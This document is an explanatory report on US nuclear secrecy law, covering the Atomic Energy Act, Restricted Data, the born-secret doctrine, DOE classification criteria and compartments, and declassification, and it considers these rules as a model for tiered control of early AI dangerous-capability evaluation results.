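# US nuclear secrecy law as a model for grading early AI capability results

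## What nuclear secrecy law and early AI capability results are

US nuclear secrecy law governs who may hold, publish and share technical knowledge about atomic weapons and atomic energy. Its core is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act defines a subject and controls nearly all data on it, whereas elsewhere in the US secrecy system information becomes secret when an official decides to protect that particular information. The Act also sets weaker controls on sensitive but unclassified nuclear information.

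AI developers have a similar sorting problem. When they test their models for dangerous abilities, they often find a skill that is harmless alone but that a dangerous ability requires. Somebody then has to decide who should hear about it, and how soon.

### Ordinary classification

Most American secrets rest on a presidential order and not on a statute. President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions, all of which must hold before information becomes classified:

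1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The information belongs to the US government, or was produced by or for it, or is under its control.
3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories. These range from military plans to the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security.
4. The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe that damage.

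Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. To read it, a person must have a security clearance for its level and a need to know its contents.

Several of the order's rules limit secrecy. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower. An official who classifies information must also set a date or event for its declassification, normally within ten years and at most within twenty-five, although that limit does not apply to information that would clearly reveal the identity of a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Basic scientific research may not be classified unless it clearly relates to national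 security. If a government employee or contractor without classification authority produces information that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, described it as the source of the rules for all three levels. A second Obama order, Executive Order 13556 of 2010, deals with material below Confidential. It created Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), a government-wide label for unclassified information that a law, regulation or policy requires agencies to protect. ISOO (2026) issued new notices to agencies on CUI in September 2026.

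### Why Congress made a separate category

Scientists sought secrecy about nuclear fission before the government took any interest in it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of Quist's history of American security classification, traces the effort to early 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold their results for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. The first attempts failed, partly because the leading French group would not join. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary; the government would do nothing. That June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers went to a small circle of researchers, with the understanding that journals would later print them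 with their original dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

One of the papers that the scientists withheld reported an early measurement on carbon, which indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. The paper did not describe a weapon. German scientists had made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist judges that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had learned of the American figure.

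The Army took over the work in 1942 and built the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, around strict secrecy. After the war Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 was meant to separate "basic scientific information", which would circulate freely, from "related technical information", which would not, but its drafters could not find a workable place to draw the line. Then, early in 1946, news broke of Soviet espionage against the atomic programme in the United States and Canada. Members of Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917, the main law against spying, gave enough protection, and the news strengthened that doubt. The secrecy provision entered the bill in committee that April, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. The blog, which is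 named after the provision, calls it "draconian".

In Quist's account, Congress reasoned that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable, and that if nobody could say which physics was safe, the law would have to cover all of it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* therefore created "restricted data", a category that covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body, found it could publish without harm to "the common defense and security". Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States risked life imprisonment or death.

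The 1946 Act reversed the ordinary classification procedure. As Restricted Data is now defined, any fact that fits the definition is restricted from the start. No official has to decide that the fact would do damage, and officials can only remove it from the category. The information does not have to belong to the government. Many readers of the Act call such knowledge "born secret", but that phrase is an interpretation and does not appear in the statute. Wellerstein, quoted in a Physics World review of his history of nuclear secrecy, writes only that the statute "was open to the interpretation".

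### What changed in 1954

The 1946 Act left almost no room for private business. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and, apart from small research installations, every plant that could produce it. A company could generally see restricted data only if it was doing defence work. From 1951 the Commission let firms join reactor study groups, of which there were eighteen by the end of 1954, but a firm that wanted to build reactors and sell nuclear power needed much more.

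In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, President Eisenhower (1954) said it was time to bring in private industry's initiative and resources. He also wanted to share some information with allies. The Act let companies own nuclear facilities under licence and use fissionable material, but the government kept legal title to the material until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* also added "industrial progress" to the purposes that the control of information was meant to serve.

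The rules on information loosened in two ways. The Commission could now release data if publication posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had required that publication have no adverse effect. More people could also see what remained secret. The Commission created a limited "L" clearance for Confidential atomic information, alongside the full "Q" clearance. In April 1955 it used its administrative powers to start an Access Permit Program, which let businesses obtain Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy for their own trade, although the new Act did not expressly provide for such access.

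However, the category of Restricted Data did not shrink. Quist finds little difference between its two definitions, and the 1954 text widened it by adding the design of weapons to their manufacture and use. Congress opened the field to industry by giving more people access to the data and making its release easier. A company doing its own nuclear research was still working on a subject the law already covered.

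### Capability results, precursory capabilities and red lines

A capability result is a finding about what an AI model can do. It usually comes from an evaluation, a structured test in which the model attempts a set of tasks. Some results don't matter for security, but others concern abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping with weapons of mass destruction, or persuading and manipulating people on a mass scale.

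The two other terms come from *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024). Pistillo and Stix both worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They use "red line" to mean a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A precursory capability, which they also call a "but for" skill, is a simpler skill without which a model could not have a given dangerous one.

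Their everyday example is a thief who wants to empty a bank vault. The thief must be a competent locksmith, which requires knowing how locks work, handling tools precisely and having good hand-eye coordination. More basically, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. All of these are precursory capabilities, and the ability to break into the vault is the capability beyond the red line. If someone tests the thief's coordination and records the score, that score is a capability result.

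The example also shows why precursors are awkward to regulate. Burglary requires good hand-eye coordination, but surgeons and watchmakers have it too, so it is almost no evidence that someone can break into a vault. Skill at picking locks is much stronger evidence. Pistillo and Stix therefore rank precursory capabilities by how close they are to a red line, which they call a zoning taxonomy. This ranking requires established red lines, and in 2024 they wrote that developers and governments still had to establish them.

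### Why withhold an early result, and why share it

One reason to keep such a result from the public is that it may help others reach the capability. An evaluation can uncover a new offensive technique, and a published account would give it to anyone who wanted it. Even a score alone helps a rival somewhat, since it shows that the capability is achievable and worth pursuing. How much a result helps depends heavily on its detail. The graphite paper contained a number that a competitor had got wrong, while a statement that a model passed a test may contain nothing a competitor can use directly.

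The other reason is competition between AI developers. If a company discloses its progress before releasing anything, a rival may rush out its own model and cut short its safety work, which would leave both companies less careful. Because of this risk, one group of researchers, whom Pistillo and Stix cite, suggested that developers wait until deployment to share detailed results.

Pistillo and Stix argue that information about precursory capabilities "may well be classified or at least controlled" if the assumptions about proliferation and racing are correct, but they do not treat either danger as proven. The condition matters because secrecy also does harm by keeping people who could have prepared for a capability from learning that it is coming.

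The main reason to share early results is to give others time to prepare. Researchers who know early that a model has acquired a precursor to a dangerous capability can study the risk and build safeguards before the capability itself arrives, and governments can adjust their plans. Outsiders can also check whether a company has reached the thresholds in its own safety policy. Disclosure at release leaves little time for this. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed even later than that for GPT-4o, releasing the model in May and publishing its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, in August.

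These reasons conflict less than they first appear to, because the public and the people who need to prepare are different audiences. Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report precursory capabilities to a government AI safety institute as soon as they find them, before deployment. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Under the proposal, the institute would restrict access to each result more tightly the closer the capability was to a red line, and could mark the information as controlled or classify it. It might also ask for security clearances for selected company staff.

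Legal authority for grading early AI capability results would come from two general executive orders. Executive Order 13526 lists the capabilities of systems relating to national security among the subjects that an official may classify, and Executive Order 13556 covers unclassified information that needs protection. Early results fit the first order badly. An official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, which is hard to do for a skill that is harmless alone. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control, but AI companies run many of the tests themselves.

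The Atomic Energy Act differs on both points. Its Restricted Data category covers a whole field of knowledge, including the early stages, and on the born-secret reading it does so no matter who made the discovery. The Act also has a separate classified category for the military use of nuclear weapons, and two unclassified but controlled categories for sensitive information about nuclear design and security. What would similar tiers add to the general orders for an AI result that is not dangerous in itself but is a step toward a red line?

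## How the government decides that nuclear knowledge is Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); or using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved into another category.

The definition contains no test of harm, so it covers a mundane fact about a power reactor as well as a weapon blueprint. It also covers data that no one has confirmed, and data that would need much more work before a weapon builder could use it. Quist notes that the Act does not describe Restricted Data as "classified". Readers infer this from the provisions for declassifying it.

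Under the born-secret reading, "all data" is meant literally and applies from the moment of discovery. In a study for Congress published in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Department of Energy, found that the Atomic Energy Commission relied on this doctrine throughout its existence, from 1946 to 1975, but almost never used the phrase. The Commission believed the doctrine covered even ideas "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

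Born secrecy closes a gap in ordinary classification. Under an executive order, a discovery stays open until an official learns of it and classifies it, and by then the discoverer may have published it. According to Quist, the premise of born secrecy is that a new nuclear discovery could matter so much to national security that it needs complete control at once. Government lawyers defended the doctrine on similar grounds in 1979, arguing that officials needed time to assess a discovery before it became public.

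The result was a huge backlog. According to Hewlett, the Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, nearly all of which needed review before release, and it took more than a year to make any substantial amount public. In August 1948 the Commission opened mathematics, instruments and most research in the physical and biological sciences. It withheld anything that involved weapons, the fission process or the properties of the heaviest elements, so unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors remained practically impossible. The government had started by keeping everything secret, and Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that nobody had thought much about the principles of classifying nuclear information until officials began to consider declassifying some of it, around the end of the war.

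### Who makes the decision

The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited control of nuclear information in 1977 but did not publish regulations on how it classifies that information until December 1997. Most of the current text comes from DOE's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which reorganised the rules and changed a few of them.

DOE settles most questions about nuclear secrets through classification guides, which list specific facts and state whether each is classified. A trained employee, called a derivative classifier, looks up the fact in the guide and marks the document accordingly. If no guide covers the fact, the Director of DOE's Office of Classification makes what the rules call an initial determination. This seldom happens. According to an article in *From the Director's Office* (2006), an issue of the office's newsletter, new Restricted Data has become rare because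 the guides already cover most of what remains secret.

Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the purpose of this part?*, new information within the three subjects is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Director rules on it. In the meantime, holders must treat papers containing such information as at least Secret. The Department of Energy raised this minimum from Confidential in 2018 because most Restricted Data turns out to be Secret.

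### How the Director decides

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, the Director can classify new information only if it concerns one of the three subjects and its unauthorized release can "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security".

The second condition, "undue risk," comes from the test Congress set in the 1954 Act for releasing data, not from the definition of Restricted Data. DOE also applies this test when data first arrives, so a harmless fact can be released at its first review instead of being kept secret unnecessarily for years.

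The Director works through three sets of rules to reach a decision. The first concerns motive. DOE may not classify information in order to:

- hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error;
- spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment;
- restrain competition;
- hold back information that needs no protection for reasons of national security or nonproliferation;
- restrict circulation unduly by choosing the wrong classification level;
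- hold back information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety.

The government next consults the regulation's presumptions, which cover six areas in which information is generally Restricted Data and fourteen in which it is generally unclassified. A new fact in a generally unclassified area may still be Restricted Data, and one in a generally restricted area may be unclassified, but anyone who argues for such an exception has to justify departing from the presumption.

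The Director then weighs seven criteria. In plain words, they are:

1. Is the information so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the whole system?
2. Would publication help someone develop countermeasures to a US weapon, or otherwise put one at risk?
3. Would it significantly help a potential adversary to develop or improve nuclear weapons, produce material for them or make other military use of nuclear energy?
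4. Would it help terrorists to develop a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear material or use such material in an attack?
5. Would publication harm US foreign relations?
6. Would publication benefit the public, for example through debate, education or economic growth?
7. Would it help a government programme by cutting its costs or making the public more willing to accept it?

The regulation doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two careful officials could disagree about the same fact. However, help to a potential adversary counts under the third criterion only if it is significant, while the fourth, which DOE added in 2018, has no such requirement for help to terrorists.

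The last two criteria are unusual because they concern what the public would gain from reading the information. None of the four conditions for classifying information under Executive Order 13526 covers this, yet Restricted Data began as the stricter of the two systems.

Finally, the Director cannot classify information if the analysis leaves significant doubt about the need to do so. This reverses the default that applies before the decision, when new information within the three subjects is secret even if nobody can say what harm its release would do.

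In 2018, the Department of Energy weakened a check on the Director by dropping two requirements from the 1997 rules: a separate justification for departing from a presumption, and an annual report. It reasoned that the Director would justify any departure while weighing the criteria, and that only one person had asked for the annual report in two decades. The public can still request specific information under the Freedom of Information Act, but requesters have to know what to ask for.

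### What the presumptions mean for partial knowledge

The presumptions are the clearest guide to how the system treats knowledge that would get someone only part of the way to a weapon. Many of the open areas have a secret counterpart on the same subject.

| Subject | Generally unclassified | Generally Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Producing nuclear material | General descriptions of the processes and the theory of how they operate | Details of critical steps or components |
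| Properties of materials | Basic science, and most properties of uranium and plutonium under standard conditions | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if they are mainly useful only for weapons work |
| Explosive yield | The yield range of a US nuclear test, along with its time and place | The specific yields of weapons |
| Weapon safety | The fact that weapons have safety features | The weaknesses of US weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use |
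| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not share or need |

Several of these pairs differ in how specific the information is. A reader who knows that a test's yield was between 20 and 150 kilotons knows something true about American weapons, but not the figure a military planner would want. Similarly, a general account of a production process lets a student understand it but does not solve the problems a builder would face.

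Other decisions depend on how useful the knowledge would be to an adversary. The properties of materials under extreme conditions are generally open, like other physics, but they are presumed secret when hardly anyone except a weapon designer has a use for them. For reactors, the decision depends on whether a feature also serves civilian industry. Knowledge with many peaceful users tends to be open, even if a weapon programme would need it too.

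None of the presumptions or criteria depends on how early in development a piece of knowledge comes. Basic science, the earliest stage, is generally unclassified. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret even after the weapons have been retired. A preliminary finding can be Restricted Data if it is specific and useful enough, and a mature, well-tested theory can be unclassified. Earliness matters only indirectly, because early findings are often vague or unreliable and therefore less useful.

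The graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940 is a hard case for these presumptions. Its subject was basic physics, so under today's rules an official would start by presuming it unclassified, and would release it if the review stopped there. But the measurement was also a specific number that could have helped the German programme, which would be a strong argument under the third criterion for keeping it secret.

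DOE has made at least one exception in which the stage of research matters. Quist, writing in the early 2000s, described a rule for new methods of isotope separation, the process that enriches uranium. Apart from two established methods, researchers could work in the open until their results showed a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material, at which point classification began.

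Of these nuclear rules, this one is closest to Pistillo and Stix's zoning taxonomy, because it leaves early work open and imposes controls as the work approaches a dangerous result. But somebody must notice that the research has crossed the threshold, and the researchers, who are best placed to notice, may already have discussed their latest results with colleagues.

Senator McMahon's 1945 bill tried to separate science from technique, a distinction that bears directly on AI capability results. According to Hewlett, the bill counted "all results capable of accomplishment" as basic science and put the techniques for achieving them in a technical category that could be restricted. People would have been free to share the fact that something can be done, but not the method. A witness before the Senate committee objected that, in his experience, scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run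 into one another in indescribable confusion".

The modern presumptions partly restore McMahon's distinction. They draw a separate boundary for each subject rather than one general boundary, and an official settles the difficult cases. This is more workable, but it depends on experience. DOE can recognise a critical step in producing nuclear material because the United States has produced it for decades and knows which steps caused trouble. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI systems would reach most red lines. An evaluator could easily separate a test score from the method that produced it, but would find it much harder to say which precursor capability is critical.

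### One finding, from discovery to decision

To see how the steps fit together, suppose an engineer at a government laboratory studies the maintenance records of a plant that produces special nuclear material. The engineer discovers that one component, K, largely determines whether the plant runs well, and writes a report that describes the plant in general terms, names K and explains how to make one that lasts.

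The classification guides do not mention K, so the question goes to the Director, and the laboratory handles the report as at least Secret in the meantime. The report's subject clearly falls within the definition of Restricted Data, because it concerns the production of special nuclear material, but deciding whether its release would cause undue risk takes longer.

The laboratory's managers want the report kept secret because it shows that they bought poor versions of K for years. The Director is not allowed to classify it for that reason. But their bad motive does not make the report safe to publish, so the Director still has to examine its contents.

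Under the presumptions, the report's general description of the plant starts out as unclassified, while the passages on K start out as Restricted Data because they give details of a critical component.

The Director then applies the criteria to those passages:

- **Existing knowledge:** trade journals mention K in lists of parts, but none singles it out, so the finding is not widely known.
- **US weapons:** the finding does not expose any weapon to countermeasures.
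- **Adversaries:** a country building a similar plant could save years by concentrating on K, which is significant help.
- **Terrorists:** a group without a plant would gain little.
- **Foreign relations:** publication might annoy allies who guard similar information, but the effect would be small.
- **Public benefit:** the public debate about nuclear policy does not depend on K, though a few manufacturers might profit from the design.
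- **Government programmes:** more suppliers could compete to make K, which would lower the plant's costs.

The lower costs are a reason to publish, but publication would also save a potential adversary several years, which matters much more. The Director would probably find an undue risk and classify the passages on K, then choose their level. The general description could stay unclassified.

The result could be the opposite if a foreign manufacturer had advertised for years that K is the part that matters and had published instructions for making it. Classification would then protect very little, and experts would wonder why the government was classifying public information. At the least, the Director would have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and so could not classify the passages.

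It would matter much less whether the engineer had discovered K's importance in a first small trial or in years of records. The Director would ask the same questions in either case. A tentative finding might help an adversary less, but if it correctly identified K and explained how to make it, being early would not exclude it from the category.

### Is new information still born secret?

This procedure is hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine. If the finding about K was Restricted Data from the moment the engineer made it, it is unclear what was left for the Director to decide.

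Quist preserves the doctrine by arguing that the Act itself classifies the information, and that officials can only recognise that a fact falls within the definition or declassify it. On his account, officials who seem to be classifying a fact are making two decisions at once, whether it is Restricted Data and whether to release it immediately. He thinks DOE worded its regulation badly, and he doubts that the Act allows officials to use "significant doubt" as a reason to leave information out of the category or to declassify it.

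Quist was writing about an earlier version of the rules, but his objection still applies. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the Director of the Office of Classification makes initial determinations, and a different official makes declassification decisions. If information is born secret, a Director who declines to classify it is in effect declassifying it, which is the other official's job.

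In a 2006 newsletter article, "Born Classified: The Phrase that Won't Die", the DOE Office of Classification told classifiers that the "born classified" doctrine was no longer in use and that "may be classified upon review" had replaced it. The office argued that the doctrine had been useful when discoveries came quickly and most of them mattered to security. By 2006 DOE had declassified many areas, so a new fact could fit the statutory definition of Restricted Data and still belong to a subject that was already open. Critics had also said that the doctrine restricted private industry and discouraged research, and some thought it unconstitutional.

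On this second reading, information within the three subjects gets temporary protection and becomes Restricted Data only if the Director finds that it should. This protection was meant to be short, and the rules of the time gave the Director 90 days to decide. The regulation's wording supports this reading, since it lists undue risk among the conditions that must be met "for new information to be classified as RD".

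However, neither a newsletter nor a regulation can amend a statute. The Act still refers to "all data", and the Code of Federal Regulations repeats that definition without adding a test of harm. In a 1980 letter accompanying Hewlett's study, DOE told Congress that born secrecy was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. By 2006 the department was describing the law differently, although Congress had left the definition in place.

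The second reading better describes what officials now do, though the first is closer to the words of the Act. The difference matters little for a government employee, who must protect a new finding until the Director rules under either reading. It matters more for someone who publishes without asking. Under the born-secret reading, that person has disclosed Restricted Data, even if the Director would have released it the next day. Under the other reading, the government would first have to show that the information deserved its classification.

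The Act does not specify whether "all data" includes the work of people with no connection to the government, and government lawyers disagreed about this for decades. Hewlett reports that in 1947 the Attorney General saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work, but admitted that applying the Act this way would be difficult. He suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source of origin", but Congress never did.

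In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, made a detailed case against the Commission's view. He argued that Congress would have explicitly mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private ideas. He also argued that the section requiring the Commission to control Restricted Data states a policy and does not grant a power. The sections on security checks cover contractors, licensees and people to whom the Commission itself gives access, which suggested to him that Congress was thinking about the government's own secrets.

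Franklin Parks, a lawyer at the Commission, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". He argued from history that Congress had passed the Act in 1946 because it feared losing the secret of the bomb, and that the Act's information provisions made sense only as a single scheme to protect that secret. Hewlett judged that Parks had not strictly refuted Barrett but had presented the Commission's authority more favorably.

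Lawyers outside the government were less persuaded that it could control privately developed nuclear data. The New York City Bar Association observed in 1967 that nuclear data was "born secret", unlike all other defence information, which was "born free", and it called the legal basis for controlling private data "fragile". A law review article that the House committee reprinted in 1980 accepted that the definition was broad enough to include private work, but argued that the rest of the Act pointed to a narrower meaning. It added that courts should not find a constitutionally doubtful power in a statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

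The courts have not settled the question of born secrecy. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but he did not rule expressly on born secrecy, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could.

Under its present rules, DOE claims authority over privately developed information, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so personally and in writing. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was secret all along. If the engineer who discovered K had worked alone, with no government contract or access to secrets, the presumption of secrecy would still apply as the regulation is written, but the Director could not have made the final decision to classify K.

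## Levels, sub-categories and declassification

US nuclear secrecy has grades in two directions. The level of a secret (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) depends on how much damage its disclosure would do. Its category depends on what the information is about, and determines which agencies control it. Sinkula (2018), in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, describes four categories, each of which uses all three levels:

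- Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy (DOE) controls alone
- Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), on the military use of nuclear weapons, which DOE controls jointly with the Department of Defense
- Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI), on other countries' nuclear programmes, which DOE controls jointly with the Director of National Intelligence
- national security information, which agencies across the government classify under Executive Order 13526

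Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still secret. "Formerly" means only that it has left the Restricted Data category.

### The three levels

The Director of DOE's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data and chooses its level. The tests are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. Information is Top Secret if it is vital to national security and officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause exceptionally grave damage. It is Secret if they could reasonably expect serious damage, and Confidential if they could reasonably expect "undue risk to the common defense and security". At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the harm.

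The nuclear rules use the same damage tests as Executive Order 13526 for Secret and Top Secret, but not for Confidential. At that level the order requires "damage", while the nuclear rules require undue risk, which is also a condition for classifying new information as Restricted Data. A fact that barely qualifies as Restricted Data is therefore Confidential, and there is no lower level for a fact that might matter later.

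The level tests are more consistent with the department's newer view that information "may be classified upon review" than with born secrecy. A fact about enrichment plants that nobody can connect with any risk meets the Act's definition but fits none of the levels.

Many early AI results would not qualify for any of the three levels, because nobody could describe an undue risk from disclosing a harmless skill. The levels could apply to a result close to a red line, but a scheme that also covered distant precursors would need a weaker grade than Confidential.

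### Clearances and compartments

The table shows which of the two Department of Energy (DOE) clearances, L and Q, a DOE employee or contractor needs. The nuclear columns come from the DOE order *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (August 2026), and the last column from the Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020).

| Level | Restricted Data | Formerly Restricted Data | National security information |
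|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | L or Q | L or Q | L or Q |
| Secret | Q only | L or Q | L or Q |
| Top Secret | Q only | Q only | Q only |

The category affects the required clearance only at the Secret level, but most Restricted Data is classified at that level. The requirement also depends on the reader's employer. Someone at the Department of Defense (the 2026 order calls it the Department of War) can read most Secret Restricted Data with a Secret clearance and a briefing, while a DOE employee with an L clearance cannot.

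Besides holding a clearance, the reader must need to know the specific information for an authorized government task. For the most sensitive subjects, the two departments have formalized this judgment by setting up compartments.

The Defense Department's compartment, Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, covers Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data that reveals how a nuclear weapon works or how its components are designed. A Defense employee needs a Top Secret clearance and a separate briefing to see it. The definition excludes several kinds of components, including those that military personnel set, maintain, test or replace, so a technician can service a weapon without learning its design.

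DOE's compartments are called Sigmas. Three are active:

- Sigma 14 covers ways in which someone could use a US weapon without authorization, or prevent its authorized use.
- Sigma 15 covers the design and function of the systems that guard against unauthorized use.
- Sigma 20 covers "crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices, and related ways of making them.

The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) requires two checks on need to know for Sigmas 14 and 15. A person must first get an access authorization, which records a general need for the subject, and must then have a specific need for each item that colleagues discuss with them or send them. Staff must also keep Sigma papers separate from other papers in the same safe.

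DOE once had many more Sigmas, and some of them separated complete knowledge from partial knowledge. Sigmas 1 and 2 held the theory or complete design of weapons, while Sigma 3 held manufacturing and military information that did not comprehensively reveal either. The department abolished these in 2011. It created Sigma 18 for information that would let another country build a weapon based on a proven American one, including complete weapon designs. The August 2026 order abolished Sigma 18 too, although the information remains Restricted Data.

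Each of the remaining Sigmas covers a particular danger, regardless of how complete or advanced the knowledge is. A design can qualify for Sigma 20 because it is crude, presumably because a group with few resources could use it. This suggests that a simple AI capability is not always further from a red line than a sophisticated one.

### Moving between categories

Information can change category without becoming public, a process DOE calls transclassification. DOE must classify information as Restricted Data before it can enter FRD or TFNI.

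DOE and the Department of Defense can move information into FRD only if they agree that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the safeguards for national security information will protect it adequately. Typical examples are the yields, numbers and deployment locations of weapons. The move makes the information easier for military staff to use, but the United States can still share it with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

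The Act's definition of Restricted Data is not limited to American weapons, so it can cover intelligence about a foreign nuclear programme. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence may move such information out of Restricted Data and into the category of Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) if they agree that intelligence work requires it and that ordinary safeguards are adequate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, information stops being TFNI once DOE declassifies comparable American data.

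For decades, the government could not return information to Restricted Data once it had been removed. This became a problem because Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) had come to include much more than deployments and stockpile numbers. In 2010 Andrew Weston-Dawkes of the Department of Energy's classification office said that FRD contained "some of the most sensitive design information", including material on use control. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, reported the remark in *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu wrote to Congress that some of this information needed stricter protection than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could then provide.

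Congress agreed, and changed the law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2013. Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, now lets DOE take weapon design information back from FRD if the two departments jointly find that:

1. the programme needs that caused its removal have ended or diminished;
2. the Restricted Data rules would protect it more appropriately; and
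3. its return is in the interest of national security.

The public could not detect such a change because both categories are equally closed to outsiders, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* pointed out. The group still welcomed the change. Its *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* explained how the government could now empty the FRD category by returning the most sensitive part to Restricted Data, releasing the least sensitive part and treating the rest as ordinary national security information. FRD nevertheless remains in the regulations in 2026.

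Any scheme that moves information to a lower tier so that more people can use it runs the risk Chu described. Some of the information will turn out to need its old protection, and by then many more people may have it.

### How information becomes public

DOE decides whether to declassify information by applying the same seven criteria it uses for new discoveries. The Act requires DOE to review Restricted Data continuously, and DOE checks its classification guides at least every five years. Members of the public can propose declassification, and people with access can also formally challenge a classification. Their agency must give an initial response within 60 days. If the agency has not answered the challenge within 180 days, they can appeal to the Office of Classification.

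DOE can release most Restricted Data on its own. It needs the Defense Department's agreement to release FRD or any Restricted Data that relates primarily to the military use of weapons. If the two departments disagree, the President decides.

Unlike national security information, Restricted Data and FRD have no set date or event for declassification, so they stay classified until officials decide to release them. Even a leak does not declassify them. If a leak is credible enough, DOE will consider declassifying the information, but in the meantime people with access may not confirm or correct it.

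The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) discussed whether to keep guarding a secret that has already been published. Some people saw no point. Others replied that an expert might recognise the correct account among many published ones, but a less experienced weapon builder could not, and official confirmation would remove that builder's uncertainty. The Council concluded that publication should count heavily in favour of declassifying a fact but should not settle the matter.

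Declassifying a fact does not automatically release the documents that contain it, because a reviewer must first remove everything else in them that is still secret. Nuclear secrets also slow the release of other government records. A law in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* required a plan to prevent the accidental release of Restricted Data and FRD when older records reach their automatic release date, so reviewers have to search those records first.

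For most of the atomic age, the public seldom learned that the Department of Energy (DOE) or its predecessors had declassified anything, because the agencies usually informed only classification officers. In June 1994 DOE began publishing a list of its decisions since 1946. The seventh edition, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), arranges the decisions by subject and notes which exceptions stayed secret at the time. DOE marked the eighth edition, dated January 2002, "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009), DOE released that edition, the last in the series, only after the group filed a records request.

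### What the reviews of the 1990s found

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an Openness Initiative, which led to two large reviews of nuclear secrecy. One, by the National Research Council, examined policy and cost. DOE estimated that its classification system cost nearly $100 million a year directly, and the Council thought the indirect costs were probably several times larger. DOE's very uncertain estimate was that it held about 280 million classified pages. Reviewing them by the standard methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years, and DOE was creating new classified documents faster than it released old ones.

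Joint control caused further delay. DOE had published a list of all US nuclear tests, but it could give yields only for those before 1962. It needed the Defense Department's consent to release the other yields, and the two departments had not reached agreement.

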